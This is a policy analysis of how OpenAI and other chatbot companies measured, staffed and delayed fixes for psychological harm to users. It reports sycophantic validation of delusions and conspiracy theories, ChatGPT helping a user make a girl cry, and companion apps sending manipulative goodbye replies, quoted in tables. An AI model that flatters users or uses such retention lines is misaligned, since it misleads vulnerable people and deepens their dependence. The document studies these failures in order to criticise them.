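Sharma and McCain's team applied a similar approach to 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. OpenAI counted users and messages rather than conversations, so the two companies' figures don't show which chatbot is safer. Most of the study concerns potential harm, but the researchers found some cases in which users had adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that Claude validated.

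The researchers also looked back through conversations that users had submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe risk appeared to become more common, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers did not attribute the increase to the models, because the kinds of people who send feedback may also have changed. Still, the analysis shows that a company can measure a trend after the fact by running a new detector over old conversations.

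OpenAI's first report on teenage users, published in October 2026, is less useful for measuring harm. According to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried in Geo News, fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. The low daily average is reassuring only about typical teenagers, who were never the main worry. If ChatGPT had 10 million teenage users (a made-up number), 2% would be 200,000 people. Time spent is also a poor measure of distress, since someone can get instructions for self-harm in five minutes.

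OpenAI also reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. It offered this as a sign that its safeguards were working, but many conversations end within any given five minutes without a reminder. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random group of users and comparing them with users who see it.

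### Why rare signs are hard to detect

In a footnote to its October 2025 estimates, OpenAI compared its detection problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The arithmetic shows which uses of a classifier these false positives rule out.

Suppose a classifier looks for suicidal planning among 800 million weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 1.2 million, really show it. Suppose it has a hypothetical sensitivity of 90% (the share of true cases it catches) and a hypothetical specificity of 99% (the share of other users it correctly leaves unflagged).

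- True cases flagged: 90% of 1.2 million, or 1.08 million
- Other users flagged by mistake: 1% of 798.8 million, or about 8 million
- Everyone flagged: about 9.1 million, of whom about 12% are true cases

The classifier also misses 120,000 people who need help. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flagged user, OpenAI would need nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers.

Real classifiers may do better or worse than this. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested three on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them from people in some kind of crisis. A filter built by Verily, the health technology company where most of the researchers work, caught 99.0% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other messages. OpenAI's general moderation model wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other messages, but it caught only 41.9% of the crises. It wasn't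 designed for some of the crisis categories, such as neglect.

The Verily filter's specificity fell to 85.9% on a second set of messages, from NVIDIA. If 0.15% of messages were true cases, about 16% of the filter's alarms would be correct at its accuracy on the first set, and about 1% at its accuracy on the second. Even these tests were fairly easy, because 91% of the crisis messages in the first set stated the danger outright and every message was presented without a surrounding conversation. OpenAI has noted that real signs of risk can be much less obvious.

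Errors also accumulate when a filter judges each message separately. A filter with 99% specificity per message would wrongly flag about 40% of healthy users who sent 50 messages in a week, if its errors were independent.

False alarms are a strong objection to drastic responses to a flag, but a much weaker one to mild responses. Calling the police on 8 million people who aren't suicidal would be a disaster. Handing their conversations to a more careful model would use some computing power and might annoy some of them. OpenAI has done roughly this since 2025.

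They are weaker still as an objection to counting, because a company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the classifier flags 1.13% of users, and the formula recovers the true 0.15%. But a small mistake about the error rates can change the result a lot. If the company believed the false-alarm rate was 1.1% when it was really 1%, it would estimate the true share at 0.04%, about a quarter of the right answer. OpenAI's caution about its own numbers is therefore reasonable. A company can fix this problem by having clinicians check a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, which takes thousands of judgments rather than millions.

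### What an A/B test could have caught

A company deciding whether to release an update can get by without an exact prevalence. It needs to know whether the new version makes things worse than the old one, and an A/B test is designed to answer that kind of question. The number of users it needs in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

where p is the share of users who normally show the sign and δ is the change the company wants to be able to detect. The 16 comes from the usual statistical standards, which are an 80% chance of noticing a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

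Possible psychosis or mania appears in 0.07% of ChatGPT users a week. A 20% increase would raise that share by 0.014 percentage points, to 0.084%. Detecting that increase would take about 570,000 users in each group, or roughly one in every 1,400 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

That assumes perfect detection. With the imperfect classifier from the earlier example, false alarms would far outnumber true cases in both groups, and the test would need more users, about 11 million per group. Each group would still be under 2% of ChatGPT's users. The test would also work only if the classifier's error rates were the same in both groups, and an update that changed how people write to the chatbot could make those rates differ.

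Deaths are harder to measure because they are rare. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, or about 2.7 per million each week. To detect a 10% increase in a one-week test, a company would need about 590 million users in each group. The total, nearly 1.2 billion, is more people than used ChatGPT in 2025.

A test lasting a full year would need fewer people, about 11 million per group. But the company would have to find out which of them had died, and no ethics committee would let it keep millions of people on a version it suspected of being lethal.

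If OpenAI had been logging warning signs, an A/B test could have detected a rise in them before an update reached everyone, though it could not realistically have detected a rise in deaths. The test of the April 2025 update compared which version users preferred and how often they came back. Counting suicidal or delusional conversations as well would have required a classifier and a larger test, but no new statistical methods.

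Even this kind of test could miss an effect that builds slowly if it runs for only a few days. Brooks's delusion lasted about three weeks. A company could address this by withholding the update from a small share of users and continuing to compare the groups for a month or two after launch.

### Using AI to find unknown failures

A classifier detects only the problems it was built to detect. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) described a way to search for problems that nobody has named yet. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood deteriorates. These "AI judges" then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, quote the evidence, and sort the problems they find into themes.

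ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened. In one, it kept telling someone who had just felt a strong earthquake that there was no evidence of a recent one in their area. In another, it helped a user with escalating tactics for making a girl cry. The judge noticed that problem partly because the user was becoming anxious.

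The method also supports the claim that developers lacked the tools. OpenAI tested models as judges against human experts' labels, and GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1. Sheahan concludes that even o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this kind of auditing. If that's right, OpenAI could not have run this search effectively before 2025.

But a worsening mood is not a reliable sign of delusion. Someone who believes he has made a historic discovery is often thrilled, at least until the belief collapses, and mania can feel wonderful too. A search that starts from unhappy users would tend to find these people late. Sheahan's published examples are mostly about bad information, broken promises and unwanted deletions of data. The judges did find some problems that users seemed not to have noticed, so the approach might extend to delusion if it started from a different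 signal, such as growing grandiosity or a sharp increase in use at night.

Developers can also simulate the conversations they worry about. In a 2026 update on its mental health work, OpenAI said it had new methods for simulating extended conversations of this kind. Developers can use simulations to test a model before release, but not to find out how many real conversations resemble them.

### The privacy cost of looking

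People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a spouse. A company that searches these conversations for signs of suicide risk or psychosis compiles some of the most sensitive information about its users, which could do lasting damage if it were leaked, subpoenaed or read by a curious employee. Users who know they are monitored may also stop confiding.

The developers have given up some information for this reason. Sheahan's judges read only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. That may leave out some of the people most at risk, if those with the most to hide are more likely to opt out. Anthropic's study used software that summarizes groups of conversations, and its researchers viewed no user data without permission. The same restrictions limited them to one transcript at a time. This is a serious loss for studying harms that build slowly,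 because the researchers could not follow a person who became more deluded over several weeks of separate chats.

Privacy matters more when a company wants to act on what it finds. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police and gave privacy as the reason. Its system for alerting parents is a compromise. By default, parents can't see their teenager's conversations, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), but the company may notify them if software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. OpenAI says it shares only what parents or emergency responders need, though its reviewers may still read what the teenager wrote.

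A company can estimate how often conversations show signs of psychological harm by labeling a random sample by machine and keeping only the totals, without learning whose conversations they were. Anthropic published its rates without identifying anyone. Privacy is a good reason not to contact a user's family over one ambiguous message, and it limits research that follows individuals over time. But it doesn't explain why a company wouldn't know roughly how many of its users talk about killing themselves.

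### What outsiders can see

Researchers, parents and regulators have far less evidence than developers. They can survey users, and Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of US teenagers say they have got emotional support from a chatbot. That figure helps estimate how many might be exposed to a bad reply, but a survey can't show what the chatbot told them, and some teenagers will keep quiet about their chatbot use.

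Company statistics don't fill the gap, because the company chooses what to measure. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. That figure would include a teenager who used ChatGPT for algebra and also discussed suicide with it that week.

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates have a similar gap. The company published how many users showed signs of distress and the percentage by which it had reduced bad replies to them, but not how common bad replies were in ordinary use. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Without the starting rate, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many vulnerable people still get a bad reply. OpenAI did publish scores on deliberately difficult test conversations, but warned that the error rates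 in those tests don't represent typical use.

Outsiders can also test chatbots by posing as users. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, Common Sense Media's researchers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teenage version in August 2026. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes the work. In reply to prompts that clinical reviewers thought deserved a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline 33% of the time before the launch and 23% afterwards. When testers talked about self-harm or an eating disorder for up to an hour on accounts newly linked to a parent's, the parent received no alert. The four alerts that did arrive were all for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

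OpenAI replied that its alerts can take hours to start working after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and that the testers may have finished too early. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing how many real teenagers its system flags, how many of those cases lead to an alert, and how long the alert takes. Testers can't learn these numbers from test accounts. Their 23% is also a share of the prompts they wrote, and may be quite different from the share of real teenagers in crisis who see a hotline number.

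A developer could also score well on public health test sets and learn almost nothing about how its product treats someone in crisis. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined roughly 19,000 queries from sets that researchers use to evaluate AI on health questions. Only 73 mentioned suicidal thoughts and 36 mentioned self-harm, and most of those came from posts on a medical forum. The tests built around conversation, which is how people use chatbots, contained only nine of the queries that mentioned suicidal thoughts and five of those that mentioned self-harm.

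### Whether the gap was a choice

If poor measurement caused the delays, companies should have made repairs soon after they got a usable measure. At OpenAI, the order was partly reversed. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which was less likely to validate users and pushed back against delusions, and Heidecke's team later estimated how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania. By then, executives had received strange emails from users, the April update had embarrassed the company, and reporters had started calling. OpenAI seems to have begun measuring and repairing at around the same time, in response to these events.

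The measurement defense is weakest for explicit talk of suicide. In spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching conversations for it, although the company had since 2024 offered outside developers a moderation model that flags self-harm. Nelson and colleagues found that this model misses many kinds of crisis, and its raw output would have been a bad basis for contacting anyone. But OpenAI was already tracking usage by the hour, and it could have made a rough count and corrected it by having clinicians check a sample. In 2020, an OpenAI policy researcher had already tested how the company's technology handled suicidal thoughts.

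The defense is stronger for delusion and emotional reliance. Particular words don't reliably identify either one, both can develop over weeks without an alarming message, and the models capable of judging long conversations are recent. OpenAI would probably have struggled to produce a trustworthy figure for either in 2023, but it could have tried simpler, indirect measures. It could have run its survey with MIT a year or two earlier. It could also have used a sycophancy test, of the kind Anthropic developed in 2022, to measure one likely cause of delusional spirals without diagnosing users.

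A defender of OpenAI might say that this is hindsight. A product with hundreds of millions of users could be harming them in more ways than any company can measure, and OpenAI's investigators already had sensible priorities, such as fraud and child exploitation. But a company chooses which harms to look for, and it may have legal reasons to leave out those it would rather not know about. OpenAI spent money in 2023 to learn how often people came back to ChatGPT, but didn't make a comparable effort to learn how they were doing until the autumn of 2024.

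## The case that safety teams lacked staff and authority

To fix a psychological harm, a chatbot company needs staff to look for it, judge what they find and persuade colleagues to change the product. An understaffed team will miss cases, and one with too little authority can find a problem and still see the product launch unchanged. Former employees and critics complain of both, but hiring more staff solves only the first. At OpenAI, having too few people to read conversations probably explains why the company missed many dangerous ones, while weak authority explains more of the delay in changing ChatGPT.

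### What OpenAI's investigators looked for

In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators were not yet looking for distress. They were already searching for child exploitation material, which the law required and for which other organizations had built tools. OpenAI uses a classifier from Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, two groups that fight child sexual abuse. It had no comparable legal duty to look for delusions and no ready-made tool for detecting them. The investigators have also continued to look for foreign influence, another early priority. According to OpenAI (2026), one investigator, Albert Zhang, focuses on misuse of AI by hostile groups in China.

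By August 2025 OpenAI did have people reading some dangerous conversations. OpenAI said that when its systems detected a user planning to hurt someone else, they sent the conversation to "a small team" that could ban the account. It described no such review for users planning to hurt themselves, whom ChatGPT would direct to a crisis line. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI similarly says that it may cut off someone who seems to be planning violence, but that in cases of self-harm it relies on ChatGPT to calm the situation and point the user towards help.

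There are decent reasons to treat the two differently, mainly privacy. But under that procedure, adding reviewers would not have led a human to read a conversation like Sophie Rottenberg's, because nobody was sending them such conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by November 2025 OpenAI was also searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Users who tried to report problems themselves could fail to get help too. When Allan Brooks contacted OpenAI, its support staff sent him replies that Futurism describes as unhelpful.

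An investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center describes a tiny, overwhelmed team that has to trawl through millions of ChatGPT messages. It opens with Sarah, who used to feel that she "read people's diaries for a living". According to the headline, the team reads the darkest chats too late to help, which is plausible given how few people have to review so many messages.

### How many readers it would take

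The hypothetical classifier in the previous section would produce 9.1 million flags a week. Reading them all, at five minutes each, would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. At an assumed $60,000 a year per reviewer, that would cost $1.1 billion a year.

No company would spend its money this way, since seven in eight of the flagged users would be false alarms. A company can instead have a second, more careful AI model check the flags first. If this model kept 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones, people could then read everything that was left, or only the most urgent 1% of it. A company that only wants to know how common the problem is can read a random sample.

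| What people read | Cases per week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged user | 9.1 million | 19,000 |
| Those the second model keeps | 1.4 million | 2,900 |
| The most urgent 1% of those | 14,000 | 29 |
| A sample of 5,000, for counting | 5,000 | 10 |

Five minutes per case is optimistic. Rottenberg's conversations ran to nearly 1,800 pages, and if each case took half an hour to review, every number in the last column would be six times as large. Reviewers also need time off from this material, and the team has to cover nights and many languages.

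So a small team will never be able to read most of the worrying conversations, and an overwhelmed team isn't by itself evidence of neglect. How the company chooses the few conversations that people do read matters more. In the example, the second model filters out 108,000 people who really are planning suicide, and the 1% rule leaves nearly all the rest to whatever ChatGPT does automatically. Managers set these thresholds, and if a harm isn't on their list, nobody is assigned to review it, however many reviewers they hire.

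Human review can also come too late. Someone in crisis may act within the hour, so a reviewer who reads the conversation the next morning can learn from it but can't help that person. The person depends almost entirely on the chatbot's replies, and improving those is the job of the people who train and test the model.

Software can do much of the reading. OpenAI uses AI judges to examine millions of conversations in multiple languages. But the company thinks the models of 2024 weren't good enough for this, and if so, the shortage of human readers was a more serious constraint then.

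OpenAI has also found many people to read chats for another purpose, improving its models. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked internal documents to show that they were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) puts the number of contractors in the hundreds. If each conversation took five minutes to read, 300 contractors could read 144,000 a week.

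The contractors could not simply switch to crisis work. They see anonymized conversations, they evaluate models rather than people, and few are likely to be clinicians. The reports date from September 2026 and don't establish how many people OpenAI had reading chats in early 2025. But they weaken the idea that a company like OpenAI can't find or afford people to do this reading. With suitable training, even a tenth of that workforce could have handled the smallest queue in the table or produced a reliable count.

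### How the break reminder stalled

Some OpenAI staff did study users' wellbeing, and what happened to their main suggestion is better evidence about authority than about headcount.

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated an advanced voice mode for ChatGPT that sighed, paused for breath and flirted. Outside testers thanked it more often than the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. A group of OpenAI safety researchers wanted to know how such a product would affect people, so they joined an MIT team that studies how people interact with computers. That autumn the two groups carried out the user survey and the month-long study described in the previous section. The 981 participants in the month-long study had agreed to use ChatGPT daily.

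Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that poor outcomes were associated with heavy use, not with voice. The heaviest users' conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and discussions of whether AI is conscious.

The result about voice is more trustworthy than the result about heavy use, because the researchers assigned participants to text or voice at random, so the groups should have been alike in other respects. But participants largely decided how long to spend with ChatGPT, so loneliness could have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. Losing a job could also cause both, by leaving someone in low spirits and with more free time. The survey can't separate these possibilities either, because it asked people about their lives without changing anything.

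The study was also too small to provide much evidence about the most serious harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, fewer than one of the study's 981 participants would have shown such signs in a given week.

The safety researchers concluded from the study that ChatGPT should nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. Nothing came of the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

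The skeptics were right that the study didn't prove heavy use was harmful. But that is a poor reason to drop a reminder, which is cheap to build, easy to withdraw and only mildly annoying if it turns out to be useless. It was also a doubt that OpenAI was unusually well placed to resolve. It could have shown reminders to a random half of its heaviest users and surveyed both halves a month later. For a wellbeing score, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

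n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of scores between people). An effect of 0.1, which most psychologists would call small, needs about 1,600 people per group. Even if only one user in 50 answered the survey, 160,000 users would have been enough, at a company with hundreds of millions. The experiment would also have supplied some of the causal evidence that the original study lacked.

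OpenAI accepted weaker evidence for changes that people liked, such as the April 2025 update, which it released despite its own testers' doubts.

A staff shortage can't explain why the reminder was delayed. The researchers had already published their study in March 2025, and the remedy they proposed needed little more than a timer and a message. Safety staff at OpenAI also had some authority, since a failed safety evaluation could block a launch. But those evaluations did not yet cover emotional reliance, so a researcher worried about it had to persuade the product team, whose members were accountable for how much people used ChatGPT.

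### When managers overrule the people who read the chats

The best-documented dispute over a flagged conversation concerns violence rather than psychological harm, but it makes the question of authority unusually easy to separate from that of staffing. Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user named Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police and that management decided against it.

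OpenAI closed the account, but Van Rootselaar opened another. The company says it didn't know about the second account until after the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which she is the suspect. Families of the victims allege that executives put the company's image ahead of safety.

That is an allegation, and managers may honestly have thought that these conversations fell short of the immediate risk of serious physical harm that allowed OpenAI's reviewers to call in the police. Many people write about violence and never commit any. In this case the classifier worked, people read the conversations, and a dozen of them spent time on a single user, so more staff would not obviously have changed the outcome.

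OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The figure comes without a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many cases involved someone in a mental health crisis or how many referrals were mistakes.

Safety researchers have also lacked resources that executives promised them. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which was supposed to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker found the team got only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That team didn't work on distressed users, so its treatment is only indirect evidence. Still, if a team with a public pledge got so little, a few researchers with an unpopular idea about break reminders had little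 reason to expect better.

Much less is known about comparable teams at other developers. The Observer's investigation *AI Psychosis* (not the study of the same name described earlier) repeats claims that former xAI employees made to The Verge in February 2026. They said that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, was "actively" trying to make its chatbot Grok "more unhinged", and that staff had become disillusioned with the company's disregard for safety. If they are right, hiring more safety researchers at xAI would help little. At OpenAI, a member of the company's outside wellbeing council told The Observer that the council meets only employees who already recognize the problem.

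### Who has left

Several people whose work touched on users' wellbeing have left OpenAI. Gretchen Krueger, the policy researcher who in 2020 had tested how the company's technology handled suicidal thoughts, left in spring 2024, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. OpenAI began its first study of emotional attachment to ChatGPT a few months later. In November 2025, Wired reported that Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, would leave at the end of the year.

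OpenAI researcher Hitzig resigned over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI researcher quits, warns its unprecedented archive of human candor is dangerous* explains that she worried less about the ads than that the company might use people's private disclosures to target the ads. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* calls her the latest in a string of departing safety leaders.

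Resignations are weak evidence that a team is understaffed, because people change jobs often in this industry, competitors pay well, and a company can replace those who leave. Those who publish essays when they leave are also likely to be the unhappiest. A more specific problem is that departing staff take their knowledge of past work with them. David Robinson, who resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years, wrote that he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Most of OpenAI's staff had therefore arrived after Krueger's tests and the arguments that followed, and someone would have had to tell them what the company had already learned.

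### Robinson's case against repairing after release

Robinson had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he criticized the company's basic method of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). His conclusion appears in the headline of a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error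 is over’* (2026).

He called his colleagues smart and hard-working but thought they lacked experience. According to a Chinese retelling of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he never met a colleague who had practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or running a nuclear reactor without a meltdown. Staff were also rushing so constantly that they seldom had a chance to consider major changes. Doubling the size of a safety team would not necessarily fix either problem.

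OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. This is probably true, but it hardly answers him, because he was criticizing the method of continual improvement after release.

A better defense of OpenAI is that Robinson's argument applies less neatly to psychological harm than to his main examples, which are AI agents that escaped the company's control. Some psychological harms are so rare, or take so many weeks to develop, that a few hundred testers would never see them before launch. Releasing an update to a small share of users and monitoring the results may be the only realistic way to find these harms, because nobody can yet simulate with much confidence how months of chatbot use will affect a lonely person.

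That defense only works if someone is monitoring for harm, and in April 2025 OpenAI wasn't monitoring for distress. It learned about its update's flattery quickly, through public mockery, because the flattery was so obvious. It had no comparable way to learn about a user who was enjoying his delusion and didn't want to complain. For psychological harm, then, Robinson's criticism applies less to releasing products early than to releasing them without monitoring.

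### Scarcity at a rich company

By late 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it rapidly hired thousands of people after ChatGPT's launch, many of them from technology giants whose products compete for attention. It eventually bought the audience measurement company it had hired in 2023. If a company this wealthy and growing this fast has only a tiny team reading its chatbot's darkest conversations, its executives have chosen, or at least accepted, the team's size.

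OpenAI couldn't spend its valuation, and it needed billions of dollars from investors for chips, data centers and expensive researchers. Good hires can also be hard to find. In 2023 few people understood both psychosis and language models, and a startup whose user numbers keep breaking records will be short of staff in nearly every department. But the hiring excuse became less convincing over time. By August 2025 OpenAI was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, so it could find medical advice when it tried. The simplest measures, such as a reminder or a count based on a few thousand conversations, needed perhaps a dozen people.

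The shortage was real for the employees involved. A reviewer with 10,000 unread conversations can't solve the problem by working harder, and it would be unfair to blame her for the ones she missed. But the shortage doesn't excuse the executives, because they set her team's size and responsibilities.

Repairs at OpenAI sped up after the spring of 2025, which is what the staffing explanation predicts if the safety teams were growing. But the company was also embarrassed and under pressure from reporters and grieving families, so the timing can't show how much extra staff contributed. Some of the help came from existing employees. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave a presentation to colleagues about making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Afterwards employees messaged him or came up to him at lunch to offer help, some with stories about their own relatives and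 friends.

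## The case that safer chatbots lose users and revenue

The colleagues who offered to help Heidecke could design a safer ChatGPT, but OpenAI would normally test it on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. If fewer of those users came back, someone would have to argue for releasing it anyway. Many critics think known harms persist because the same chatbot behavior that hurts a few users keeps many others returning. Experiments provide fairly convincing evidence that people like a chatbot that flatters them, but weaker evidence that a company would lose many users by stopping the flattery.

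### Selection without bad intentions

Suppose a developer builds several versions of a chatbot, gives each to a random group of users and releases the one with the highest retention. If flattery brings people back, that version will tend to be one of the more flattering ones. The developer then builds the next candidates from it, so small increases in flattery can add up to a large one without anyone intending or even noticing it.

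Rare harm would hardly change the result of a test that compares chatbot versions by retention. Suppose 60% of users normally come back the following week, and a new version keeps one in 100 of those who would have left. That raises retention by 0.4 percentage points. If the new version also harms one user in 10,000 so badly that they never return, retention falls by only 0.006 points. It would have to drive away about one user in 150 before the test showed a loss. Some harmed users don't leave. Someone in a delusional spiral may open the chatbot more than ever, and the test would count that person as a success.

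Competition between companies can have the same effect. If one developer makes its chatbot less flattering and its users move to a rival, the more flattering product gains market share. Executives willing to accept lower retention may still fear that outcome.

This can explain the delays only if flattery brings people back and the company lets retention outweigh other evidence. OpenAI released the April 2025 update despite its testers' doubts, which is some evidence of how much weight it gave retention. Outside researchers can test whether flattery brings people back.

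### Whether people prefer a chatbot that flatters them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 Americans to discuss a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half the participants, and to treat the same kind of behavior as unreasonable and unjustified for the other half.

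People who got the flattering version were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

An expanded version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), appeared in Science the following March and brought the total to 2,405 participants in three experiments. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, read one reply, and wrote to the other person in the dispute. The letters contained an apology or admission of fault 75% of the time after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. These letters are better evidence of harm than a rating scale, because the participants had to decide what to write.

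These participants didn't seem to recognize the problem. They described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Customers can often put pressure on a company by avoiding a bad product, but they are unlikely to do so if they don't notice what is wrong with it. The flattery also didn't work only on a vulnerable minority, since Cheng and colleagues found much the same effects after accounting for age, personality and experience with AI.

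The 13% figure probably overstates what an honest chatbot would lose. The alternative in the experiment was a chatbot instructed to disapprove of whatever the user had done, which would put off many people who could tolerate some honest advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version to compare. A developer would more likely replace a flattering chatbot with one that sympathizes first and then asks how the other person saw the quarrel, which the experiments didn't test. The participants also reported only an intention to return, and people who say they will use a product again often don't.

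A longer experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed users for three weeks. By the end, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. When participants could choose among several styles of reply, a majority picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, although they didn't think its advice was better.

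So the preference can last through several weeks of use, long enough to affect most A/B tests. The reason people gave is mildly encouraging for developers, because a chatbot can show that it has understood someone without telling them they are right. If users value feeling understood, a company might be able to drop much of the flattery and keep most of the appeal.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

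Companion apps sell a simulated friend, partner or character, so they depend on users' attachment more openly than ChatGPT does. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

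On five of the six apps, 37.4% of the replies to users who tried to leave were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Some replies accused the user of leaving too soon. Others pleaded, hinted at a secret, or described the character physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time.

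Flourish's result is good evidence that a companion app doesn't have to behave this way, but it is a single app and differs from the others in more than its finances. The audit also can't show where the manipulative lines came from. A company might have written them into the model's instructions, or the model might equally have learned them from romantic fiction or from training on messages that kept earlier users talking. The last would be selection of the kind described above.

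De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such lines work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once, and the researchers measured how long they stayed. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that behaved like that.

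| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average time spent after it | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that the user left without answering | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 48 |
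| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every manipulative line kept people longer than the polite farewell, but enjoyment didn't explain the effect in any condition. Curiosity explained some of the extra time when the chatbot promised one more thing. Anger led people to write more messages but not to stay longer. About three-quarters of the people who kept writing were repeating that they wanted to leave.

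The last column suggests that some manipulation would eventually drive customers away. Pleading and threats annoyed people so much that a developer who tracked cancellations might well remove them. But the line that promised one more thing kept people chatting longest and did not raise their intention to quit. A company that chose its lines carefully for long-term retention would therefore drop the pleading and threats but keep that line.

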